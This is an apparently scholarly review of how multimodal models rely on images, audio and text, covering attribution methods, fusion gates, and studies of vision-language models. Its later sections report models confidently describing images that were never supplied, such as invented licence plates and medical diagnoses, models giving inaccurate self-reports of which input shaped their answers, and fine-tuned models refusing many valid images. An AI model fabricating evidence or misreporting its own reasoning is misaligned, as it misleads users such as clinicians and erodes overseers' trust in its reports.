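Suppose two models each predict a 20% risk of death from a patient's notes, and then receive an X-ray that belongs to somebody else. The first model's prediction rises to 60% and the second's to 22%. Compared with the notes-only prediction, the X-ray added 40 percentage points in the first model and 2 in the second. Both figures are faithful to the models, and the 40 points reveal a fault in the first one. An attribution method that gave the X-ray 2 points in both would look more sensible but hide the fault. A drop in credit when an input is corrupted is therefore evidence of a good attribution method only if another test shows that the model also relied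 less on that input.

### Six speech recognisers in noise

In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic studied six models that transcribe speech from sound and a video of the speaker's lips. Three of them (Llama-AVSR, Llama-SMoP and Omni-AVSR) feed both inputs to a large language model. The other three (AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR and Whisper-Flamingo) use a smaller decoder. The test clips came from the benchmarks LRS2 (BBC programmes) and LRS3 (TED talks). Noise levels ranged from no added noise to a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels, at which the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

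Each short slice of audio or video is a player in the Shapley calculation, and zeros replace hidden slices. The Shapley values measure changes in the log-probability of each token the model generated. The audio share uses the absolute Shapley values, as in MM-SHAP.

On LRS3, most models had an audio share of 63% to 73% in clean speech and 39% to 46% at −10 dB. Whisper-Flamingo's share fell mainly in heavy noise, from 66% at 0 dB to 40% at −10 dB, while AV-HuBERT's fell more gradually. Auto-AVSR's stayed at about 57% throughout. The table gives the audio share in percent for the four models tested on LRS2.

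| Noise level | Llama-AVSR | Omni-AVSR | Auto-AVSR | Whisper-Flamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65.4 | 59.9 | 56.5 | 94.7 |
| 10 dB | 64.5 | 59.9 | 56.4 | 94.5 |
| 5 dB | 63.3 | 58.2 | 56.4 | 94.2 |
| 0 dB | 62.2 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 93.1 |
| −5 dB | 52.7 | 48.8 | 55.9 | 90.2 |
| −10 dB | 46.0 | 42.7 | 55.3 | 88.3 |

Cappellazzo and colleagues suggest that Auto-AVSR barely adapts because it combines the inputs using fixed learned weights. They attribute Whisper-Flamingo's high shares on LRS2 mainly to its video encoder, which was fine-tuned on LRS3 but not LRS2.

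A second analysis of the 20 longest clips divides each transcript into five stages and calculates the audio share for each stage. In clean speech, the share rose from 65% to 71% over the transcript for Whisper-Flamingo and from 63% to 72% for Omni-AVSR. In noise, it dipped in the middle and recovered towards the end. AV-HuBERT's share varied by less than three points.

The third analysis found that, in every model, early sounds and lip movements contributed mostly to early words, and late ones to late words. For AV-HuBERT's audio, the score for this alignment fell from 2.90 in clean speech to 1.70 at −10 dB, so the pattern was weaker but still present. The noisy audio was still affecting the words spoken at that moment, though a misheard sound would also produce this pattern.

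### Is an audio share of 40% too high?

Cappellazzo and colleagues expected the models to depend almost entirely on the lips at −10 dB, and they interpret the audio's remaining share of the credit as a bias towards audio. The models may rely on audio too much, but noisy audio can also be the best evidence a model has. Four of the six were never trained to transcribe from video alone. In clean speech, removing the audio multiplied the error rate by ten to a hundred for most of the models, while removing the video barely changed it. The type of noise also matters. At −10 dB, the models got 26% to 41% of words wrong against a babble of other voices, but only 3% to 8% against music or environmental sounds, so relying on the audio was clearly reasonable with music or environmental sounds.

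The audio's share of the credit can also stay high when the audio is causing errors, because the Shapley values explain the word the model produced, right or wrong. Suppose a speaker says "mat", which looks the same on the lips as "bat", and noise in the audio makes the model transcribe "bat". If the audio raised the log-probability of "bat" by 2 and the video raised it by 1, the audio gets 67% of the credit for the wrong word.

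Taking absolute values adds to the problem, because slices of noisy audio whose effects cancel out still count towards the audio share. Sampling error may also push the share towards 50%. The three models built on language models receive equal numbers of audio and video slices, so estimates that were nothing but error would give each modality about half the credit. A six-second clip has about 75 slices of each, and the 2,000 sampled combinations amount to only about 13 random orders of the slices. Cappellazzo and colleagues found that smaller samples gave more variable results, especially in heavy noise. A second sampling method gave similar shares, but it would have the same bias.

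The results for easy and difficult clips fit this account. At −10 dB, Omni-AVSR's audio share was about 45% whether it transcribed a clip well or badly, and Whisper-Flamingo's was between 38% and 45% with no consistent trend. Cappellazzo and colleagues conclude that the models don't adjust to difficulty. But a measure that ignores correctness could also produce similar shares whether the audio helped or misled the model.

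A direct test would compare the error rate at −10 dB with and without the audio. If removing the audio reduced errors, the model would be relying on it too much. The published removal test covers only clean speech.

### Do gates close on a bad input?

A gate could reduce this reliance by giving a noisy input a smaller weight, but training does not guarantee this. Shim, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning*, tested NetGated, an earlier gated network, on phone-sensor recordings of activities such as walking and sitting. In two thirds of the examples, they replaced eight of the nine sensor channels with random noise. They then compared the weight of one acceleration channel when it was among the noisy channels with its weight when it was the only clean one.

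During training, their own network, ARGate+, has an extra branch for each channel that predicts the activity from that channel alone. When a branch has a high loss, training pushes that channel's weight down.

| Network | Weight when the channel is noise | Weight when it is the only clean one | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | – | 62.1% |
| NetGated | Often about 0.4 | Often low | 62.9% |
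| ARGate+ | 0.06 to 0.10 | Mostly 0.33 to 0.45 | 67.1% |

ARGate+'s weights are much more sensible, but this accounts for only a small part of its accuracy. A version that shared parameters with the extra branches but didn't use their losses to guide the weights already scored 65.7%. Most of ARGate+'s total weight also still goes to noise. The weights sum to 1, so a weight of 0.33 to 0.45 on the clean channel leaves 0.55 to 0.67 for the eight channels of pure noise combined.

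In *Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* (Rheude, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2026), a gate shifted weight away from the corrupted input on an artificial task. The model had to find the correct item A, given two clues, B and C. It scores each candidate by multiplying the three embeddings number by number and adding up the products, so an error in one clue is multiplied by the other embeddings. The gate replaces a clue's embedding e with a mixture, we + (1 − w)n, where w is the gate weight and n is a learned neutral embedding. When Rheude and colleagues replaced either clue with its counterpart from another example, the gate gave that clue less weight than the other. With one clue wrong in every example, the model found the right item 87% of the time with the gate and 33% without it.

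Rheude and colleagues nevertheless say they do not consider the weights interpretable, only useful for coarse trends. Their results support this caution, since B and C have mirror-image roles in the task but had average weights of 0.34 and 0.16. In a medical dataset, the gate hardly changed the embeddings of the laboratory values (the cosine similarity before and after was 0.94), although their average weight of 0.37 suggests strong suppression. A separate setting controls how strongly the gate acts, so the weight alone does not show how much of the input gets through.

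Another gate appeared to respond when a modality was removed. In *Segregate, Refine, Integrate*, Filippakopoulos, Kallioras and colleagues (2026) removed the video from a sentiment model's input at test time. The visual gates closed and the audio gates opened, mostly in the earlier layers, although the model had not been explicitly trained to do this. They interpret this as the model shifting its reliance to the audio.

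This result is puzzling given the design they describe. The audio pathway receives only the text and the audio, and the text pathway takes no other input, so removing the video should leave the audio gates unchanged. Either the software differs from the description or the published shifts measure something other than the raw gate values. Closing the visual gates would not shut out the video, because the final layers also receive the video encoder's output directly. Filippakopoulos and colleagues do not report how the model's predictions changed in this test, and they leave conflicting inputs to later work.

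Shim and colleagues and Rheude and colleagues both report gate weights and accuracy under the same corruption. In both studies, accuracy was higher when the weights moved away from the bad input. None of the three studies compares the change in a gate's weight with the change in the bad input's effect on the output. Without that comparison, a reader can't treat the weight as the input's contribution, because the two can differ. In the prostate models of Shu and colleagues, the encoders turn a missing scan (all zeros) into features that are all zeros, so the scan adds nothing to the weighted sum, whatever weight the gate gives it.

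### Weighting modalities by estimated quality

Some models calculate the weights from an explicit estimate of how trustworthy each modality is. *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) contrasts this with attention and ordinary gates, which tend to favour whichever modality carries the strongest signal. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, use late fusion with weights that change from case to case:

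f(x) = Σₘ wₘ(x) fₘ(xₘ), with wₘ(x) = αₘuₘ(x) + βₘ and αₘ < 0

- fₘ(xₘ) is the list of scores that modality m's own classifier gives to the possible answers.
- uₘ(x) is the estimated uncertainty of that classifier for this case.
- αₘ and βₘ are constants. Since αₘ is negative, more uncertainty means less weight.

The uncertainty is an "energy" calculated from a classifier's scores, in its simplest form −log Σₖ exp(scoreₖ). For example, a confident classifier that gives two answers scores of 4 and 0 has an energy of −4.02, and an undecided one that gives both a score of 1 has an energy of −1.69. With α = −0.2 and β = 0, their weights are 0.80 and 0.34.

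The theoretical argument depends on the covariance between a modality's weight and its loss, which is negative if the weight tends to be low when the loss is high. Suppose the image is clear in half the cases, with a loss of 0.2, and noisy in the rest, with a loss of 1.0. A fixed weight of 0.5 gives an average weighted loss of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Weights of 0.8 for clear images and 0.2 for noisy ones have the same average but reduce the weighted loss to (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0) / 2 = 0.18. The difference, −0.12, is the covariance. Swapping the two weights would raise the weighted loss to 0.42.

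Zhang and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the error is no higher with changing weights than with fixed ones if two conditions hold for every modality. The changing weight must have the same average as the fixed one, and it must not be positively correlated with that modality's loss. The proof covers yes-or-no predictions. It compares upper limits, so the actual error could still be higher with changing weights. The second condition depends on assuming that the estimated uncertainty rises with the loss. They found that energy alone did not satisfy this assumption well enough, so they added a training penalty that lowers the weight of examples that were hard to learn.

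They then corrupted half of the modalities with noise. The table compares the accuracy of their method with late fusion that uses fixed weights.

| Dataset | Clean, fixed | Clean, quality-weighted | Heavy noise, fixed | Heavy noise, quality-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Depth V2 (types of room) | 69.1% | 70.1% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| SUN RGB-D (types of room) | 62.1% | 62.1% | 47.3% | 48.6% |
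| Food-101 (dishes) | 90.7% | 92.9% | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| MVSA (sentiment) | 76.9% | 78.1% | 55.2% | 61.3% |

On Food-101, the correlation between weights and losses strengthened from 0.50 on clean data to 0.74 under heavy noise, so the weights tracked quality there. But the changing weights may not be the main reason for the gains. On NYU Depth V2, a version with the training penalty but without the uncertainty-based weights scored 55.4% under heavy noise, almost the same as the full method.

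A later method, Predictive Dynamic Fusion, adds a second condition, which is that a modality's weight should also rise when the other modalities have high losses, as *AGF-Net* (2026) explains. For each modality, it learns to predict the probability given to the correct answer and uses that prediction as the modality's confidence, because predicting losses directly is unstable.

These methods can only detect corruption that makes a classifier less certain. A sharp X-ray of the wrong patient could produce a confident prediction and receive a large weight.

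### Do the quality scores change anything?

*When Does Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Matter?* (Moon, Pillai and Campbell, 2026) tested whether such weights help by shuffling the quality scores between test cases while keeping the trained model and the inputs the same. A recording might therefore get the score of a much clearer one. If the model benefits from scores that indicate which input is good, its accuracy should fall.

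The experiments used StressID, which has speech, face video and body signals from 65 people doing stressful or relaxing tasks, and CMU-MOSEI, which has clips of people giving opinions on 250 topics. The quality scores came from properties of the raw signals, such as how blurred a video was. In the simplest version, each modality's weight was its score divided by the sum of all modalities' scores.

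Shuffling the real scores changed balanced accuracy by at most about 0.01 with all three fusion models on StressID, and by 0.004 on CMU-MOSEI. When Moon and colleagues instead built scores that reflected deliberate corruption, shuffling them lowered balanced accuracy by 0.071. With scores that reflected which modality's prediction was correct, the drop was 0.346. The fusion rules could therefore use good scores, but the real scores had almost no correlation with whether a modality's prediction was correct (between −0.03 and −0.01), and even a clear recording can capture an uninformative moment.

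Moon and colleagues conclude that the real scores barely affect the model's decisions, but they measured accuracy, which can stay the same even when many predictions change.

They also argue that better weights could have helped, because always picking the best modality for each case would have raised balanced accuracy on StressID by about 0.36. That figure is misleading because picking the best modality requires knowing the answer, and two of the three classifiers did no better than guessing (0.48 and 0.45, with 0.59 for audio). If their errors were independent, at least one would be right by luck in almost 90% of cases.

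### When the inputs conflict

Corruption is most dangerous when it makes one modality contradict another. *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues, 2026) created such conflicts by corrupting particular modalities for particular classes. Its model, C²MF, computes a "context" from all the inputs and their corruption patterns. The context sets the weights of a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents a probability distribution. The circuit can compute an exact result with one modality's prediction left out, so it doesn't need a substitute for that prediction. A modality's "credibility" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the predictions with and without it.

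Tenali and colleagues report that C²MF's accuracy in heavy noise is up to 29% higher than that of models that use the same reliability estimates for every case. Part of this gain may come from how they created the conflicts. The class determined which modality they corrupted, so the corruption pattern was a clue to the answer, just as a missing X-ray is a clue in a hospital that scans only sick patients. C²MF receives that pattern as part of its context. Corrupting modalities at random within each class would remove the clue.

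The credibility score measures influence. Suppose the prediction for a class is 50% without the text and 90% with it. The text's credibility is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37, whether the text is accurate or corrupted. A high score for a corrupted text would correctly show that the model relied on it too much, but the name "credibility" suggests that the text was reliable. The score also misses part of the text's influence, because the context still contains the text when the circuit leaves out the text's prediction.

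## Do models that take images or sound use them, and report it correctly?

Vision-language and audio-language models answer in free text, which makes a modality's contribution harder to measure because each answer is a series of predictions, one for each token. But a researcher can also ask these models which input they used and check whether the answer is true, which is impossible with most classifiers.

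### Shapley shares for a written answer

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended their MM-SHAP score to models that generate text. Words and image patches are still the players, but the calculation has extra steps:

1. The model answers with the full input.
2. The researchers hide parts of the input and measure how the probability of each token in the answer changes. Each input part j gets a separate Shapley value φⱼₜ for each output token t.
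3. They divide each value by the total for that output token, so that every output token counts equally: rⱼₜ = φⱼₜ / Σᵢ |φᵢₜ|.
4. They average each input part's ratios over the output tokens, keeping the signs.
5. They drop the signs, add up the averages for each modality, and calculate the text's share of the total.

Suppose a model reads one word and one image patch, and writes "red bus":

| Output token | Value for the word | Value for the patch | Ratio for the word | Ratio for the patch |
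|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| bus | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The text's share is 0.50 / 0.75 = 67%. The patch made "red" more likely and "bus" slightly less likely, so its two effects partly cancelled in the average.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested four models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows their results on 100 questions about photos from the VQA dataset. Each model gave an answer and then explained it. In a separate run, it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

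| Model | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation | Text share, reasoning | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% | 72% | 31% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% | 39% | 26% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% | 61% | 39% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% | 86% | 84% |

The text's share of an answer was at least 84% for every model on every dataset, compared with about 52% for the older LXMERT on VQA. The models may still have used the photos. Hiding the question leaves a model with nothing to answer, so the question's words get a lot of credit even when the choice between "red" and "blue" depends on the photo. mPLUG-Owl3 answered 86% of the questions correctly, which would be hard to do without using the photos.

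The image mattered more for explanations than for answers. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this an inconsistency, and ask why a model would use the image to explain an answer that hardly relied on it. One possible reason is that explanations often describe the scene, which requires the image whether or not the answer did. A larger image share therefore doesn't show that the explanation correctly describes what decided the answer.

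### A music model that did better with less sound

In *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, Morais and Fuentes (2025) applied MM-SHAP to two models that answer multiple-choice questions about music clips. They divided each clip into as many segments as the question had tokens, then silenced segments and masked tokens. Qwen-Audio answered 44% of the questions correctly with an audio share of 0.23, and MU-LLaMA answered 30% correctly with an audio share of 0.50.

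The more accurate model therefore relied more on text. But two models are too few to establish a general pattern, and MU-LLaMA was barely better than guessing among four options. Its even split may also reflect sampling error, which can push shares towards half, as with the speech recognisers.

Morais and Fuentes also used a different formula, which skips steps 3 and 4 and adds up the absolute values. In the "red bus" example, it gives the word 0.16 and the patch 0.32, so the text's share is 33% instead of 67%. Shares from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

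The audio share also depends on the task. When Morais and Fuentes asked Qwen-Audio to describe the clips, its audio share rose to 0.73. Unlike a request for a description, a multiple-choice question contains the words of the correct answer, which the model can copy.

A sound can be decisive even when the audio share is low. In one clip, the segments that most increased the probability of the word "bell" included the moment when a bell rang. Morais and Fuentes saw the same pattern in other questions about a single sound, though they found only 13 such questions.

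### Answers about images that nobody supplied

Some models describe an image even when there isn't one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and gave them to models without any images. They call an answer a mirage if it describes the missing image without expressing doubt.

Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60% in tests. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

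The invented details were specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342. Asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

In another test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five types of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching an image. It diagnosed a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common answers. However, the prompts stated that one image was attached. This resembles a failed upload in some software, but it makes a mirage more likely than if a user had forgotten to attach the image.

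### Does a high score show that a model saw the image?

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The table shows the three benchmarks with published counts for three of the models. Each cell lists accuracy with images first, then without.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | Guessing |
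|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% / 43.8% | 63.5% / 44.9% | 68.8% / 32.1% | About 20% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% / 43.9% | 65.9% / 49.2% | 77.8% / 37.9% | About 20% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% / 47.9% | 68.0% / 49.6% | 81.0% / 44.6% | About 25% |

All three models scored much better than chance even when they weren't given the images, so either the questions contain clues to the answers or the models had seen some of the questions in training. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a model used an image.

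The images still made a large difference. Asadi and colleagues report that every model scored more with the text alone than it gained when the images were added, but by their own counts, this is false for Gemini-3-Pro. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

The share of accuracy kept without images also includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly with an image and 50% without one, the rate expected from random guessing. It keeps 62.5% of its accuracy, although it learned nothing from the text.

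The clearest evidence that a question's text can contain clues to its answer comes from a small language model that cannot process images. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison, as well as radiologists, whom it beat by more than ten percentage points on average. This exposes a flaw in ReXVQA, but it doesn't mean the other models ignored the X-rays, because the small model had the advantage of training on the benchmark's question style.

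To get a fairer benchmark, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left only 23% to 26% of the questions. Luck could account for much of the loss. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on about 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the removal, partly because the procedure discards questions that are easy for the models, so the 15.4% does not measure how well GPT-5.1 interprets images.

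### Looking for mirages inside the network

A model might also answer without using an image it received. Nobody can tell this from the answer alone, so Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of it in the activations of two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL.

They ran each question with and without its image, then labelled the response given with the image. The label was "mirage-like" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model objected, in the run without the image, that it could not see one. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the model's activations.

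To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic, they rephrased each question four times and looked for pairs with the same image but opposite labels. The table compares a linear probe trained on these pairs with a classifier given only the words of the responses. Guessing would score 50%.

| Benchmark | Ovis, activations | Ovis, words | Qwen, activations | Qwen, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
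| VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The activations were more informative than the words, but sometimes only slightly. Another probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 97% for Ovis on VQA-RAD. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the label also came from comparing the model's runs with and without the image.

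Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text. In the other, it internally forms something like a false image and answers from that. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not change the activations to see whether the answers changed.

A bigger problem is that the label "mirage-like" may cover responses for which the model did use the image. Suppose a model would guess "no" to a question about pneumonia without an X-ray, but when given one, reads it correctly and answers "no" for that reason. The response may still count as mirage-like because the two answers match.

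### Teaching models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to how models are trained. They prove that the lowest training loss a model can reach without the image is higher than the lowest it can reach with the image by I(A; V | Q), the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. This equals the image's uniqueness plus the synergy. If questions nearly give away their answers, training barely favours models that use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so models never learn how to respond to them.

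The method first trains the part of the network that passes image features to the language model, by contrasting the right image for a question with wrong ones. It then pairs each question with four images: the right one, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and one from a different field. The model learns to answer when shown the right image and decline when shown any of the others.

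Ahmed and colleagues tried this on ten models, some of them with several random seeds, and tested each version on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models gave mirage answers to between 45% and 88% of the blank and wrong images. Afterwards, the rate was between 3% and 18%. The table gives averages over four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Image shown | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
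| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Refusal to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The trained models also refused to answer questions about many valid images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 3.5% to 25.0% of them, depending on the seed. One version of InternVL3-8B cut its mirage rate to 2.9% but refused 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. A developer can reduce these refusals after training by making the refusal token less likely. In one test, this cut refusals of valid images from 29% to 10% but raised the mirage rate from 6% to 10%.

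Training on wrong images was essential to the result. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on valid images, its mirage rate on their development questions rose from 45% to 96%. Adding blank images to the training data eliminated mirage answers for blank images, but the model still gave them for 92% of wrong images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the overall rate at 77%.

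This training offers little protection when an X-ray is filed under the wrong patient's name. The remaining mirages were most common for chest X-rays, where the right and wrong images look alike. For example, a question about signs of pneumonia can also be answered from another patient's chest X-ray.

Mirage rates from different studies are not always comparable. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a study of a detector that screens images before the model answers, divides the number of errors by the total number of inputs, including the quarter that are valid. Ahmed and colleagues divide by the number of blank and wrong images only, so the rates in *Detect Before You Leap* must be multiplied by 4/3 before the two are compared. The rates also depend on the judge's accuracy. When people checked a sample of the responses, they confirmed only about 60% of those that Ahmed and colleagues' automatic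 judge had called mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

### Asking a model what it used

Javadov and colleagues tested whether models can report their own dependence on each input. The ten models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open-weight models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. There were four tasks:

- *Film genres.* The model chooses from 23 genres, given a plot summary and a poster. Either input may matter more, depending on the film.
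- *Parity.* The model decides whether a mathematical function is even, odd or neither, given its formula and its graph. Either is enough in principle.
- *Maximum flow.* These are the network problems described earlier, given as a table of capacities and a drawing.
- *Driving.* The model answers a question about a traffic scene, given images from six cameras. The researchers split the cameras into two sets of three and treated each set as an input. The dataset records which camera shows the answer.

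Every model answered with both inputs and with each input alone, using a prompt that asked only for the answer. In separate runs, a longer prompt also asked for a self-report. When the model had both inputs, it had to report what it would have answered with each one alone. When it had only one, it had to report what it would answer with both, and label the input it had "sufficient" or "insufficient".

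Asking for a specific answer makes the claims testable. If a model predicts that the poster would add the genre "Horror", the researchers can supply the poster and check whether the model then adds that genre.

### One film, step by step

Suppose a model gives these genres for a film:

| Prompt | Inputs | Genres |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plot and poster | Crime, Drama, Mystery, Thriller |
| Plain | Plot | Crime, Drama, Mystery |
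| Plain | Poster | Horror, Thriller |
| With self-report | Plot and poster | Crime, Drama, Mystery |
| With self-report | Plot | Crime, Drama, Mystery |

When given both inputs, the model reports that the plot alone would have led it to answer "Crime, Drama, Mystery" and the poster alone "Horror". To find the *stated* attribution, the researchers check which of these two answers matches the model's actual answer in the same run. Only the plot answer matches, so the stated attribution is "plot alone".

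The *executed* attribution applies the same rule to the plain runs. The model gave four genres when it had both the plot and the poster, and it did not give the same four with either one alone, so the executed attribution is "both needed" and the self-report was wrong.

Given only the plot, the model answered "Crime, Drama, Mystery", described the plot as sufficient, and predicted that the poster would not change its answer. Its plain answer with both inputs added "Thriller", so the prediction was also wrong.

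Both verdicts depend on details of the method. If two answers counted as the same when they shared at least three quarters of their combined genres, answers sharing three of four would match. The executed attribution would then be "plot alone", and the poster would count as having changed nothing. The prediction would also be correct if both answers came from the self-report prompt, because the model gave the same three genres under that prompt with and without the poster.

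### How often were the self-reports wrong?

Ten models, four tasks and two choices of missing input make 80 settings. Restoring the missing input changed more answers than the model had predicted in 78 of them, and changed no answers in the other two. The table gives the median over the 20 settings for each task.

| Task | Predicted changes | Actual changes | Inputs called insufficient | Changed answers that the model had flagged |
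|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 11.6% | 13.9% |
| Parity | 0% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Maximum flow | 0% | 34.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Driving | 1.8% | 28.7% | 16.5% | 58.6% |

For parity and maximum flow, the second input adds no information, so it would be correct to predict no change if the models read both inputs equally well. But most of them read the text much better than the picture, so the prediction is wrong. On maximum flow, accuracy was typically about 32 points higher with the table of capacities than with the drawing.

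When a model classifying film genres flagged its input as insufficient, restoring the other input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of cases. Javadov and colleagues describe such warnings as precise but rare. However, about 70% of film answers changed overall, so random warnings would have been right almost as often.

The models also misjudged what each input alone would have supported. For films, they claimed in 49% of cases that only the plot would have been enough, but this was true in 26%. They claimed in 14% of cases that both inputs were needed, but both were actually needed in 38%.

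The models were overconfident about films, but on the driving task they underestimated how often one input was enough. Including films where either input alone was enough, the poster was sufficient for 36.5% of films, and the models reported 36.9%. The overconfidence about films therefore comes from the plot, at least in the totals, which can match even when individual claims are wrong. On the driving task, the models reported that the first set of cameras would have been enough in 72% of cases and the second in 69%, but the actual figures were 81% and 74%.

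The driving task also shows that a self-report can locate the evidence without describing the model's behaviour. When a model's report named one set of cameras as decisive, that set contained the right camera 97% of the time, compared with 87% when the executed attribution pointed to one set. The test had only 55 questions. A report that names the right camera is useful to a driver checking the scene, but the model may have given the same answer without that camera.

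### Changing the prompt

The self-report prompt included a sentence instructing models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing, and describing this as the expected response in that case. This may have encouraged them to predict no change, so Javadov and colleagues tried four other wordings on Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Deleting the sentence raised the median predicted change for films from 10.3% to 32.0%, while the actual change was 68.8%.

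Across the four alternative wordings, the actual change was larger than predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons, equal in eight and smaller in four. The models usually underestimated the effect of the missing input with every wording, but the size of the error depended heavily on one sentence in the wording.

Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. For the two small Gemma models that could do this reliably, the median gap between actual and predicted changes was 42.1 points without reasoning and 40.9 with it.

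The self-report prompt also changed the answers, even when the inputs stayed the same. The next table compares this change with the effect of restoring a missing input when both runs used the plain prompt. The figures are medians for the eight open-weight models.

| Task | Answers changed by restoring the input | Answers changed by the self-report prompt, one input | Answers changed by the self-report prompt, both inputs |
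|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 60.6% | 59.8% | 55.5% |
| Parity | 6.7% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Maximum flow | 26.0% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Driving | 26.2% | 19.0% | 11.8% |

When both sides use the same prompt, the actual changes are still well above the predicted ones, so the mismatch between prompts does not explain the main result. But asking for a self-report changed almost as many film answers as supplying an entirely new input did.

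### Does a changed answer show dependence on the modality?

Many of the changes in the film answers may have had little to do with what the restored input contained, because the answers were so unstable. Adding a poster also changes the wording of the prompt, and a small disturbance can add or drop a genre. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the information in the restored input from the model's sensitivity to any change. Whatever the cause, the models predicted that their answers would stay the same, but many answers changed.

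The strict matching rule widens the gap between actual and predicted changes. For the open-weight models, the median rate of actual change for films was 72.1% when the genres had to match exactly, 62.9% under the three-quarters rule and 22.1% when half of the combined genres had to match. Predicted changes fell from 8.8% to 6.5% and 0.4%, so the models underestimated the effect under every rule.

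Rewording the plain prompt without changing the inputs would show how often wording alone changes the answer. Supplying a poster from another film would show whether the poster's content matters or only its presence. After allowing for both effects, a researcher can attribute the remaining dependence to the right poster.

A change caused by the poster may still come from the title printed on it rather than from the picture. Posters usually show the film's title, and Qwen3.5 35B-A3B achieved 93% of its full score on film genres when given only the title. A model that reads the title and recalls the film is using the image input mainly as text.

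An unchanged answer is just as hard to interpret, because an input can change the model's probabilities substantially without changing its answer. Comparing probabilities would reveal the effect, but many commercial models return only text.
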